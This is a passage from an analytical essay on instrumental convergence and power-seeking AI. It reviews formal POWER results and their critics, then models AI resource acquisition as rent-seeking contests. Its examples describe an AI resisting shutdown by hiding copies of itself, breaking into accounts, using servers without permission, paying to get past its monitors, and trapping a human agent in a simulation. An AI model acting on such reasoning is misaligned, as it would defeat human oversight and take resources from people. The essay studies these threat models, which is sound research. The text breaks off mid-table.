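Here $R$ is a reward function, which gives each state a number, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward the agent collects starting from $s$ if it acts as well as possible. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

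Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After shutdown, the agent receives one such number forever, which averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent picks the better of two such numbers, which averages 2/3. The left-hand room falls in between. The table gives POWER for a very patient agent and, under the same assumptions, the chance that each choice is best.

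| Choice | What the agent can do afterwards | POWER | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Stay in one state | 0.50 | 24% |
| Go left | Stay in one state or alternate between two | 0.58 | 29% |
| Go right | Stay in either of two states | 0.67 | 47% |

The agent avoids shutdown about three times out of four, mainly because there is one way to be shut down and several ways to keep running. In a larger world, with a thousand other states where the agent could stay, shutdown would be best about one time in a thousand.

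### What "most reward functions" means

The percentages in the table depend on how we draw the rewards. If every reward function in $\mathcal{D}$ gave a reward only for shutdown, shutdown would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that holds for any starting distribution, so they take a reward function, list every way of giving the same numbers to different states, and count how many of these relabellings make each choice best.

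In the eight-state example, a reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest has eight versions. For a very patient agent, two versions favour the left room, two favour the right room and only one favours shutdown. The other three put the reward in the starting state or an entrance to a room, which the agent passes through only once, so they don't affect its choice.

The two rooms tie in this comparison, but the right room does better under other reward functions. Suppose one state has a reward of 10, shutdown has a reward of 6 and every other state has a reward of 0. If the 10 is in the upper state on the left, the agent can collect it only every other step, for an average of 5 per step, so it shuts down. If the 10 is in the upper state on the right, the agent goes there and stays.

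Turner and colleagues proved that at least as many reward functions make the right-hand room better as make the left-hand room better, whatever the reward values and the discount rate. The proof pairs each reward function that makes the left better with one that makes the right better, by swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of the matching states on the right. Different reward functions always have different partners, so those that make the left better can't outnumber those that make the right better. The same method works whenever the futures open to the agent after one choice include a relabelled copy of those open to it after another.

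"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also proves that, for an agent maximizing its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least as many reward functions as shutting down is. In Pac-Man, one wrong turn can end the game, while the other directions lead to thousands of patterns of play. Most reward functions over the game's states don't resemble its score, but most still make it best to stay alive.

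Even in the model, the best action for a goal does not always lead to more POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. But going north-east is best for twice as many reward functions as going north, because for most of them the more powerful position is a detour.

The results apply to agents that act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. POWER is defined by what an agent could achieve with the best policy, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER for agents that cannot find the best policy. They only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they state that they have not proved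 that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Open options and Russian roulette

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but finds much less convergence. In a single decision between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. They do favour acts that leave less to chance, and in many cases they lead an agent to keep its present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues, however, that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

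The other tendency Gallow finds is towards choices that allow more choices later, which is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day from a known list of ten, and the game ends when it takes one. The first day's prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so the agent will usually wait.

But keeping options open is different from staying alive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many involve playing at least one round, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow adds that killing everyone might leave an AI with fewer choices to make, because people's decisions keep giving it new ones.

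The roulette example depends on how Gallow draws the agent's desires. How much the agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other, so a world in which it dies early is as likely to be its favourite as any other. A system that wants digits of pi, by contrast, likes two worlds with the same number of digits equally, and likes worlds in which it dies early less because they contain fewer digits. If real AI systems have goals of that kind, survival is useful to them. But that is an assumption about which goals AI systems will have, and Gallow's main objection is that the argument is supposed to work without one.

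### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad's first objection, *premise shifting*, is that Turner and colleagues prove that many agents would avoid shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe needs a different claim. Shutdown avoidance would explain why people could not easily stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. POWER is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to save the whales or drink green tea.

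Defenders could answer that an AI avoiding shutdown is a problem even if its aims are modest, because people can no longer correct its mistakes. They could also point to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose theorems are about resources. Both answers help, but neither shows that an AI would go as far as disempowering humanity. That depends on what more it would gain and what it would lose by going that far.

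*Threat durability* concerns whether designers could easily fix the problem. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything in both rooms, so by the same counting argument most agents should go there. On this reasoning, we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If defenders reply that a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, they give up the idea that the number of states matters, which they needed to show that agents avoid shutdown.

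Defenders could instead count only what the agent can bring about in the outside world. An agent in Dreamland has no more effect there than one that has been shut down, so the number of dream states doesn't matter if its goals are about the outside world. An AI that keeps running can usually still choose to do nothing, so it has every option shutdown would leave it, plus others. This seems a good answer, but it covers only goals about the outside world, which is narrower than "most reward functions".

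The last challenge, *motivational inertness*, seems the most serious. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states on the left, 1 to each of two states on the right, and 0 to everything else, so it shuts down. Most ways of shuffling those values would make it do something else, but the agent acts on the values it has. Similarly, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that preference is not a matter of luck just because there are many worse things one could do to her.

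Turner and colleagues partly accept this point, acknowledging that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. To answer the objection fully, defenders need evidence about training, some of which Thorstad discusses. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they were supposed to open. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal of morality. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

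An AI system's sensible answer to a question is only weak evidence of what it would do while pursuing a goal, since it could recognize that a plan is wrong and carry it out anyway. The examples of bad training show that goals can go wrong, but not that they do so on the scale a catastrophe would require. Counting reward functions cannot settle this, because it leaves out how training selects among them.

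### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney defends a modest version of the thesis. In the model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. The agent has more power at one point than at another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes from the first. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, prefers some outcomes to others, and is no more likely to favour one outcome than any other.

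If one path offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to take it. If the path also lets the agent improve on everything the other offers, whatever the agent's goals, the agent is practically certain to take it and would accept at least a small risk to do so. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may come close to meeting this second condition, because they improve an agent's chances at almost anything.

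Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which path gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4 and leaves each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome takes the first path, which rules that outcome out. An agent that only wants to reach one outcome takes the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

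The exception is an agent that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. With almost any goal, such an agent has reason to seek that power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict very little in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get close to controlling everything.

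### The missing rival

An AI's chance of gaining nearly absolute power depends partly on what others do to stop it, and none of these results includes that. In Turner and colleagues' model, the rules for moving between states are fixed, so they do not change in response to what the agent is trying to do. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents, although later work extends the measure to several agents. In Tarsney's decision trees, the probabilities of chance events are also fixed.

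Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends will order whatever pizza any one of them suggests, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Joseph Carlsmith, another writer on AI risk whom Tarsney quotes, says that an agent with problematic aims will generally have incentives to gain power "other things equal", a condition that doesn't hold when somebody is resisting.

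Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model can include other agents only if the main agent can predict the results of its actions. In the paperclip example, the agent always spends 4 units of energy to get 10, for a gain of 6. If the people in the region valued those 10 units as much as the agent does and could also spend energy to keep them, the outcome would be uncertain. In a Tullock contest with $r = 1$, each side would spend 2.5 units and have an even chance of winning. The agent would still have a reason to fight, but its expected gain would fall from 6 to 2.5.

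## Which ways of gaining resources are contests

An agent that wants 10 units of energy from a region where people live can fight for them. It can also buy them or build a power station of its own, and a contest model fits neither of those. Acquiring a resource is a rent-seeking contest if it passes four tests:

- *Rivalry*: somebody else wants the resource or already holds it.
- *Fixed prize*: effort does not make the resource any larger.
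- *Sunk outlays*: nobody can recover what they spend, whether they win or lose.
- *No benefit to others*: the effort produces nothing that anyone else values.

The five firms competing for the import licence pass all four, but small changes would make them fail. If only one firm applies, it has no rivals and collects the 100 at almost no cost. If a firm spends its 16 on finding a cheaper way to ship the machines, it creates new value instead of competing for the 100. If the ministry auctions the licence, the losing bidders keep their money and the winner's payment goes to the treasury, so the bidding uses up almost no resources. If the ministry offers 100 for the best design of a new machine, the firms still spend money they cannot recover to compete for a fixed prize, but the public gets a better machine, so this is a contest but not rent-seeking.

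Real cases often pass a test only partly. If each firm's report gave the ministry information worth 6, the firms would waste 50 of the 80 they spend. The tests also classify only the effort, and an owner can lose a great deal even when neither side makes much effort. For example, a burglar can climb through an open window and take 100 from a householder who spent nothing on locks.

### Six ways an AI could gain resources

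| What the AI does | Rivalry | Fixed prize | Sunk outlays | No benefit to others | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns money and rents computing power | Yes | Only in the short run | No | No | Production and trade |
| Lobbies for a licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Rent-seeking contest |
| Takes over accounts it does not own | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contest, if the owner defends them |
| Uses idle servers | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mixed |
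| Resists shutdown | If the operators want to stop it | Yes | Yes | Usually | Contest |
| Mines an unclaimed asteroid | If others want it too | The claim, not the usable metal | Yes | No, if it sells the metal | Production, or a mixture |

Suppose an AI charges customers 100 for software they value at 150, and pays 60 for computing power that cost the supplier 40 to provide. The customers gain 50, the supplier gains 20, and the AI has 40 left over. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for this kind of activity, the "A-corp", which would hold the resources that AI agents earn and spend. It argues that because every agent needs computing power to run, control over an agent's resources gives people leverage over what it does.

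Other people want computing power too, so the AI still has rivals. If no new servers are available this month and the AI offers 12 for one that a hospital rents for 8, the hospital must match the offer or go without. But the extra 4 goes to the server's owner, so the bidding uses up no resources, and high prices encourage suppliers to build more servers. The AI could later spend what it earns on a contest.

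Lobbying is the same kind of contest as competing for an import licence. Suppose a government will give one company permission to draw power from a crowded grid, and an AI spends money lobbying for its own company to get the permit. The rent is the permit's value beyond an ordinary return on the data centre. If the AI gives officials accurate information about the grid, that part of its spending has some value to the public.

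An AI that breaks into accounts is like Tullock's burglar. Attacking the accounts doesn't add to the money in them, and neither the attacker nor the owner can recover what they spend on attack and defence. If the owner never notices, the AI takes everything with hardly any contest.

Idle servers are harder to classify because "idle" can mean several things. A company may keep spare machines for sudden surges in demand, in which case it is already using them as insurance. If it has no use for a machine tonight, running it might cost the company 0.50 in electricity and be worth 3 to the AI, so a trade at any price between those two would leave both better off. If the AI uses the machine without asking, the company loses only the 0.50, but it may spend far more on catching intruders. Several AI systems could also race to seize the same machine, which would be a contest even if the owner did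 nothing.

Rent-seeking includes spending to keep something as well as to obtain it, so resisting shutdown can qualify. The prize is control over whether the system keeps running, which the AI and its operator may value very differently. Turner and colleagues' agent avoided shutdown in a world where nobody was trying to shut it down. Once an operator is trying, the AI may spend effort hiding copies of itself and the operator may spend effort finding them, and neither effort benefits anyone else. If the AI instead makes itself so useful that nobody wants to shut it down, it keeps running by producing something.

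A single miner on an unclaimed asteroid is just producing metal. Suppose instead that several miners could go, the metal is worth 100, a mission costs 30, and whoever arrives first gets it all. Three miners with equal chances would each expect to win about 33 and would set out, while a fourth would expect only 25 and stay home. The three missions cost 90 in total. One would have been enough, so 30 of that is an ordinary cost of production and the race wastes the other 60.

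### Power that one side gains and another loses

In several of these cases, the answer depends on whether two parties want incompatible things. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) studies the extreme case, a *constant-sum game*, in which the players' rewards add up to the same total $c$ whatever happens, so anything one player gains, the others lose.

They first extend POWER, which averages how well a single agent could do over many possible goals, to games with several players. Let $\sigma$ be everyone's strategies and $\sigma_{-i}$ the strategies of everyone except player $i$. Player $i$ has a goal $t_i$, drawn at random, and chooses an action $a_i$. If $f_i$ is the reward that player can expect, then

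$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

In words, hold the other players' strategies fixed, find the best that this player could do for each possible goal, and take the average. Stavrianos and Turner prove that in a constant-sum game

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma) \ge c$$

and that the two sides are equal only in a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. The best a player could do is at least as good as what the player is actually doing, and what the players are actually getting adds up to $c$. The sum of POWER is therefore larger than $c$ unless everyone is already doing their best.

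For example, suppose people keep computing capacity worth 10 in a room with two doors and can lock only one of them. An AI can try only one door. If that door is unlocked, the AI gets the capacity; otherwise, the people keep it.

| The people | The AI | The people's POWER | The AI's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lock the left door | Always tries the left door | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Always lock the left door | Picks a door at random | 5 | 10 | 15 |
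| Pick a door at random | Picks a door at random | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the top row, the AI gets nothing, but its POWER is 10 because it could win every time by trying the right-hand door. When it starts picking at random, its POWER stays the same and the people's falls from 10 to 5, because they can no longer count on its mistake. When the people also pick at random, the AI's POWER falls to 5. Stavrianos and Turner make the same point with chess. Two beginners can both have the power to win, since a perfect player in either one's place would beat the other, but two perfect players can't both have it.

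A commenter on their post, adamShimi, found the result "pretty obvious", because playing better in a game of this kind leaves less for everyone else. Turner replied that the theorem had surprised him because he had expected total POWER to be the same however well people played. adamShimi then became somewhat more enthusiastic. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, disliked the implication that total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share instead.

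The complaint that the result is nearly true by definition seems right about the part that matters most for AI. The theorem assumes that the players' interests are completely opposed, and the dispute is about whether that holds between AI systems and people. Stavrianos and Turner conjecture, but have not proved, that POWER is also scarce when interests conflict only partly.

A Tullock contest is not a constant-sum game either, because what the players spend goes to neither of them. When two players each spend 25 on a prize of 100, their payoffs add up to 50. A constant-sum game captures their rivalry but leaves out the 50 they waste. If both spent nothing, either could take almost the whole prize by switching to a penny, so their POWER would add up to nearly 200. In equilibrium, where each spends 25, it adds up to 50.

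### Two agents in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence* (2022), Harris and Suo used simulations to test whether agents would come to compete even if their final goals were unrelated. The simulations are tiny by present standards, but their design is unusually clear. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. They move around a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 possible pairs of positions, and each agent gets a random reward between 0 and 1 for each pair.

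The human agent learns first, while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then hold the human's behaviour fixed and train the AI to respond to it as well as it can. This is meant to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour barely changes while it learns. They repeat the process for many pairs of reward functions and average the results to find each agent's POWER at each pair of positions.

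The correlation between the agents' rewards measures how similar their final goals are, from 1 for identical goals to 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between their POWERs measures whether the same positions are useful to both, and a negative value means that positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

In the maze experiments the goals were always unrelated, so the correlation between rewards was 0. The correlation between POWERs was negative every time:

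| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (discount rate 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (discount rate 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The human generally had more POWER at a junction, where it had more choices, and less when the AI was at one. Preventing the agents from sharing a cell gave short-sighted agents a common interest in keeping apart, because both did worse when they stood next to each other and blocked each other's way. The same rule increased conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from sealing it in. This advantage appeared quite suddenly once the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

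Earlier experiments in the same series used a grid of nine cells. The correlation between the agents' POWERs was about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated and 1 when their goals were identical. It rose to zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2, so agents with unrelated goals still competed.

Some of this competition comes from how Harris and Suo drew the rewards. Each reward depends on where both agents are, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own position, and the agents could share a cell, neither's POWER would have depended on the other's position and the correlation would have been zero. Real goals need not depend on where both agents are. The goal of calculating digits of pi doesn't depend on where people stand, although achieving it may depend on the electricity they use. The sealed corridor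 is better evidence of competition, because the AI gains there by physically restricting what the human can do.

The human agent also never adapts, so it cannot learn to avoid the corridor, and neither agent has to choose how much to spend on blocking or escaping. The simulations therefore give an example of rivalry between agents with unrelated goals, but they do not show how much such agents would spend on it. Harris and Suo describe their findings as anecdotal examples and not a systematic investigation.

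### Gains won through institutions

None of these models includes a government, although classic rent-seeking usually depends on one. Buchanan's *Rent Seeking and Profit Seeking* (2008, first published in 1980) argues that people have always sought rents, but that institutional changes in the twentieth century created new opportunities to do so. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) describes how AI could create many more.

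The economist Carvalho's scenario is a deliberate worst case. It begins with governments, anxious about growth and competition from other countries, exempting AI companies from rules on land use, energy, intellectual property and data protection. They also help finance the companies, protect them from theft by foreign powers, and limit competition among them. Each exemption is a rent, as in the import licence example, so companies have a reason to spend money on getting it.

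The favoured companies can then buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and other businesses, and exploit customers who depend on them. Suppose a firm pays 40 a year for an AI service that replaces staff who cost 140. Once the staff have gone and the firm has rebuilt its operations around the service, the provider can raise the price to 130. The extra 90 is a transfer, and raising the price costs the provider almost nothing. The waste comes from what rivals spend to become the provider and what customers spend to avoid becoming dependent on it.

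Carvalho expects the companies to spend some of their profits on lobbying, political patronage and persuading the public, and to use the resulting influence to win further privileges. A company that controls much of the world's cognitive labour could also withhold it from a firm or a whole country, as a union withholds labour in a strike.

This is close to Krueger's rent-seeking society, and the contestants are people rather than AI systems. In Carvalho's words, the pressing problem is "Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI". An AI system might write the lobbyist's letters or generate the company's profits without wanting anything for itself. Instrumental convergence would therefore add little to the explanation.

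The market power in this scenario depends on advanced AI remaining expensive and difficult to copy. Carvalho, writing in January 2025 just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that others could download and run, acknowledges that cheap AI would weaken the leading companies. Another part of the argument applies even if AI becomes cheap. Owners of capital and political leaders have had reasons to support schools, hospitals and the vote, because they needed workers and feared unrest. If machines can do the work and suppress the unrest, those reasons disappear. Carvalho thinks the power to set prices could then grow into a power to expropriate, and cites economists who model production and fighting together.

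One of Carvalho's remedies is to choose some legislators and minor officials by lot. In a Tullock contest, this is equivalent to setting decisiveness to zero. Spending would not change anyone's chance of winning a seat, so nobody would spend anything to win one. This would remove only part of the contest, because lobbyists could still try to influence the people chosen.

### Losing influence without a fight

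*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work. About 60 percent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI systems replaced most workers, businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people need, and governments would have less reason to keep them healthy, educated and content.

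Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. A government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens can give them less attention and buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. Taxes on AI profits could have a similar effect. If the government used them to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on the government for their income.

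Much of this process fails the tests for a contest. Suppose a farm pays 10 to rent a field, and a company offers 30 to build a data centre there. The owner accepts, and food becomes a little more expensive. If this happens to many fields while wages are falling, some people may become unable to afford enough food. The farm and the company are rivals for a fixed amount of land, but the farmer loses no sunk outlay in the bidding, and the owner keeps the rent. Dissipation is therefore zero, even though people have lost the land.

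People could also become richer while losing influence. If the economy grows from 100 to 1,000 and people's spending rises from 90 to 200, they can buy more than twice as much, but their share of spending falls from 90 percent to 20 percent. To the extent that influence over what an economy produces depends on shares of spending, trade that benefits both sides can still move influence from one to the other, because shares always add up to 100 percent.

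It matters who owns the money used to outbid the farmer. If it belongs to people, then some people are outbidding others, as in Carvalho's scenario. Kulveit and colleagues reply that some AI systems might in effect own themselves, or that they might make decisions too quickly and on too large a scale for their owners to supervise. The second possibility seems more plausible because it requires no change in the law, but an owner who cannot follow each decision may still be able to limit spending or replace the system.

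*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents contributing and no single one to blame. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such accounts share the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The accounts depend heavily on that assumption, because businesses and governments would still need people if AI could replace only some of them.

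Contests do arise in politics. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some kinds of regulation, and they cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public opinion. People who wanted to keep their jobs or influence would have to lobby against such companies, and they would face the free-rider problem that keeps many lobbying campaigns small. If their share of income was also falling, they would have less to spend on each new campaign relative to those companies.

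## What a contest model predicts for an AI that wants resources

Lobbying campaigns, break-ins and struggles over shutdown are usually contests, so we can use a contest model to estimate how much effort each side will make and who is likely to win. The estimate depends on what winning is worth to each side and what it gives up by competing. The value of winning is a sum of money for a firm that wants an import licence, but for an AI it depends on the AI's final goal.

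### From a final goal to a prize

The value of the prize, $V$, is how much more winning would advance the AI's goal than losing would. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes an AI that wants to make paperclips, which require zinc that people own. The AI has a "derived demand" for zinc, meaning that it wants zinc only for making paperclips. If steel worked just as well and nobody else wanted the steel, the zinc would be worth nothing to the AI.

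Suppose an AI could win 100 units of energy. It makes one paperclip from each unit, always wants more paperclips, and gives up one paperclip for each unit of effort, so its $V$ is 100. A second AI has nearly finished everything it wants to do. It would use only 4 of the 100 units, and each unit of effort is as bad for it as losing one of those 4, so its $V$ is 4. Each AI competes against people who value the energy at 100 and whose effort is just as effective. In a Tullock contest with $r = 1$, the first AI puts in 25 units of effort and wins half the time, while the second puts in about 0.15 and wins about 4 percent of the time.

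But the second AI holds back only because it has a better use for its effort. Prizes and outlays have to be in the same units, so $V$ is really a ratio:

$$V = \frac{U_{\text{win}} - U_{\text{lose}}}{c}$$

Here $U$ measures how well the AI's final goal turns out, and $c$ is how much of that the AI gives up for each unit of effort. A modest goal is not enough to make an AI peaceful, because an AI that has nearly finished its work may have a warehouse full of idle machines it can use in the contest. If this reduces $c$ to a hundredth of its earlier value, $V$ rises from 4 to 400. The AI then puts in 64 units of effort, more than the AI that always wants more paperclips, and wins 80 percent of the time.

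Concern for people also lowers $V$. The superintelligence in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* gives human welfare zero weight. If it instead gave a loss to people half the weight of an equal gain to itself, taking 100 units from them would be worth 50 to it, and if it weighted the two equally, taking those units would be worth nothing to it.

Contest theory predicts how much effort an agent will spend for a given value of $V$, but it cannot predict which goals AI systems will have. Instrumental convergence gives, at most, a reason to expect that $V$ is above zero for many goals, without determining how large it is. Tarsney showed that no general ranking by power can predict the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown.

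### When effort costs the AI less

An AI might need fewer resources than people to exert the same effort in a contest, perhaps because it works faster or can run many copies of itself. The *cost advantage*, $k$, is the human side's cost per unit of effort divided by the AI's. The human side includes any AI systems that work for it, so better defensive tools would lower $k$.

Suppose that the AI puts in effort $a$ at a cost of 1 per unit, people put in effort $h$ at a cost of $k$ per unit, and both sides value the prize at $V$. With $r = 1$, the AI's chance of winning is $a/(a+h)$. Each side increases its effort until one more unit adds exactly as much to its expected winnings as it costs:

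$$\frac{hV}{(a+h)^2} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{aV}{(a+h)^2} = k$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives $a = kh$. The AI puts in $k$ times as much effort as people do, but each unit costs it $k$ times less, so both sides spend the same amount. Putting $a = kh$ back into the first equation gives $h = V/(1+k)^2$. The AI therefore wins with probability $k/(1+k)$, and each side spends

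$$\frac{kV}{(1+k)^2}$$

Subtracting this from each side's expected winnings leaves $k^2V/(1+k)^2$ for the AI and $V/(1+k)^2$ for people. Corchón's general formula for unequal contests gives the same chance of winning. For a prize of 100, the results are:

| Cost advantage $k$ | AI's chance of winning | Each side spends | Share of the prize wasted | AI's expected payoff | People's expected payoff |
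|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 18% | 81 | 1 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.99 | 2% | 98.01 | 0.01 |

At $k = 9$, people spend 9 on a one in ten chance of keeping 100. That chance is worth 10, so they are slightly better off fighting than giving up. At $k = 99$, they spend 0.99 on a chance worth 1. The contest wastes less as the AI gets stronger because each unit spent on defence achieves less, so people spend very little, and the AI then needs to spend very little to beat them. An observer who saw only this low spending might wrongly conclude that neither side valued the prize much.

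### Luck and the highest bidder

The all-pay auction, in which the side with more effort always wins, gives a similar pattern. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) gives the average outlays of two rivals who value the prize at $v_1$ and $v_2$, where $v_1$ is larger, as $v_2/2$ and $v_2^2/(2v_1)$ respectively. If both sides value the prize at $V$ but effort costs one of them $k$ times as much, that side puts in as much effort as it would if it faced the ordinary cost and valued the prize at only $V/k$. In money terms, each side then spends $V/(2k)$ on average, and the total waste is $V/k$.

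For a prize of 100, the waste is 100 at $k = 1$, about 11 at $k = 9$ and about 1 at $k = 99$. People never put in more than $V/k$ units of effort, because that many would cost them the whole prize, so the AI never needs to put in more either. At $k = 9$, people put in no effort eight times out of nine, and the AI wins about 94 percent of the time. The AI's expected payoff is about 89, and people's is zero.

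People do much better when luck matters more. For $r$ between 0 and 1, the AI's chance of winning is $k^r/(1+k^r)$. At $r = 0.5$ and $k = 9$, the AI wins only 75 percent of the time. Each side spends about 9.4, almost the same as before, but people's expected payoff is about 16 instead of 1. At $k = 99$, their expected payoff is about 5 instead of 0.01. A forecast for people therefore depends as much on how reliably the side with more effort wins as on how large its lead is.

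### When effort gets cheaper for everyone

New technology may make effort cheaper for both sides. If better software cuts the cost of attacking computer systems from 1 to 0.1 per unit of effort and the cost of defending them from 9 to 0.9, the attacker still has a ninefold cost advantage. Each side puts in ten times as much effort, spends as much as before and has the same chance of winning. The cost of a unit of effort also cancels out of total spending in Corchón's formula for equal players.

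Frankel and Kartik similarly found that a large relative advantage reduces waste when people spend money to prove their quality. Under the usual assumptions about costs, the share of the benefit that candidates waste on a test depends on how quickly the cost of the test falls as a candidate's quality rises. Making the test harder for everyone does not change that share. In the simplest case it is $\beta/(\beta+\sigma)$, where $\beta$ measures how steeply the rewards rise with quality and $\sigma$ how steeply the costs fall. Candidates waste half of the benefit if the two are equal, and a tenth if the costs fall nine times as steeply as the rewards rise.

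The result does not hold for every contest. In the noisy contest of *Success functions in large contests*, halving the cost of effort doubles the share of the prize that the players use up, because the noise stays the same size while the effort needed to overcome it costs less. A lower cost can also lead players to spend when they otherwise would not. In an earlier example, two rivals for a prize of 100 spent nothing, because a unit of effort cost 1 and added only 0.5 to a player's expected winnings. If its cost fell to 0.4, each would want to start spending.

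### Unequal stakes and more than one AI

The two sides may also value the prize differently. If winning is worth $V_A$ to the AI and $V_H$ to people, then at $r = 1$ the AI's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{kV_A}{kV_A + V_H}$$

and each side spends its own stake multiplied by $p(1-p)$. Halving the AI's stake therefore does as much to its chances as halving its cost advantage. An AI that barely wants the prize can still win it if fighting is cheap enough. Take the AI that would use only 4 of the 100 units, without the idle machines, and give it a cost advantage of 99. It wins about 80 percent of the time while spending about 0.64, and people spend about 16 trying to stop it.

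With equal costs, the two sides together spend $V_AV_H/(V_A+V_H)$, which is always less than the smaller stake. Corchón shows that a player whose stake is more than about 2.4 times its rival's does better in the contest than it would if a coin toss decided the winner.

These results assume that each side knows how much the other wants the prize, which is unlikely when one of them is an AI. Kirkegaard studied an all-pay auction in which each rival knows only its own value and the range the other's value comes from. If one of two equal rivals becomes likely to value the prize slightly more, both spend more on average, whereas with full information neither would. When one rival values the prize much more than the other, the weaker rival spends almost nothing, with or without full information. So discouragement is a safer prediction for a very unequal contest than for a nearly equal one.

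Adding a second AI makes things worse for people. Suppose two AI systems want the same 100 units and each can fight at a cost of 1 per unit of effort. If people stay out, each AI spends 25, for a total of 50. A first unit of effort from people would then give them about a 1 in 50 chance of keeping the 100 units, which is worth 2. If people's cost per unit of effort, $k$, is 2 or more, that first unit costs at least as much as it is worth, so people do not fight at all. Against a single AI, they would always fight at least a little. At $k = 9$, the second AI raises the waste from 18 to 50 and cuts people's expected payoff from 1 to zero.

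*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how workers choose which online contests to enter, sets out the rule for any number of players. At least two always compete, and the weakest may drop out. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses the same kind of discouragement to explain why few groups compete for political favours and the low spending behind the Tullock paradox.

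### When trying has a fixed cost

So far the AI has always had a reason to fight, if only a little, because a very small effort costs very little. In practice, it may have to pay a fixed cost before it can fight at all, such as the computing time it takes to find a way past its monitors. Call this cost $F$, and suppose that people begin to defend themselves only after the AI has paid it. The AI tries if its expected payoff from the contest is more than $F$:

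$$\frac{k^2V}{(1+k)^2} > F \qquad\text{or}\qquad k > \frac{\sqrt{F}}{\sqrt{V}-\sqrt{F}}$$

For a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 64, the threshold is $k = 4$.

| Cost advantage $k$ | Does the AI try? | Total spent, including the fixed cost | AI's expected payoff | People's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 | 0 | 100 |
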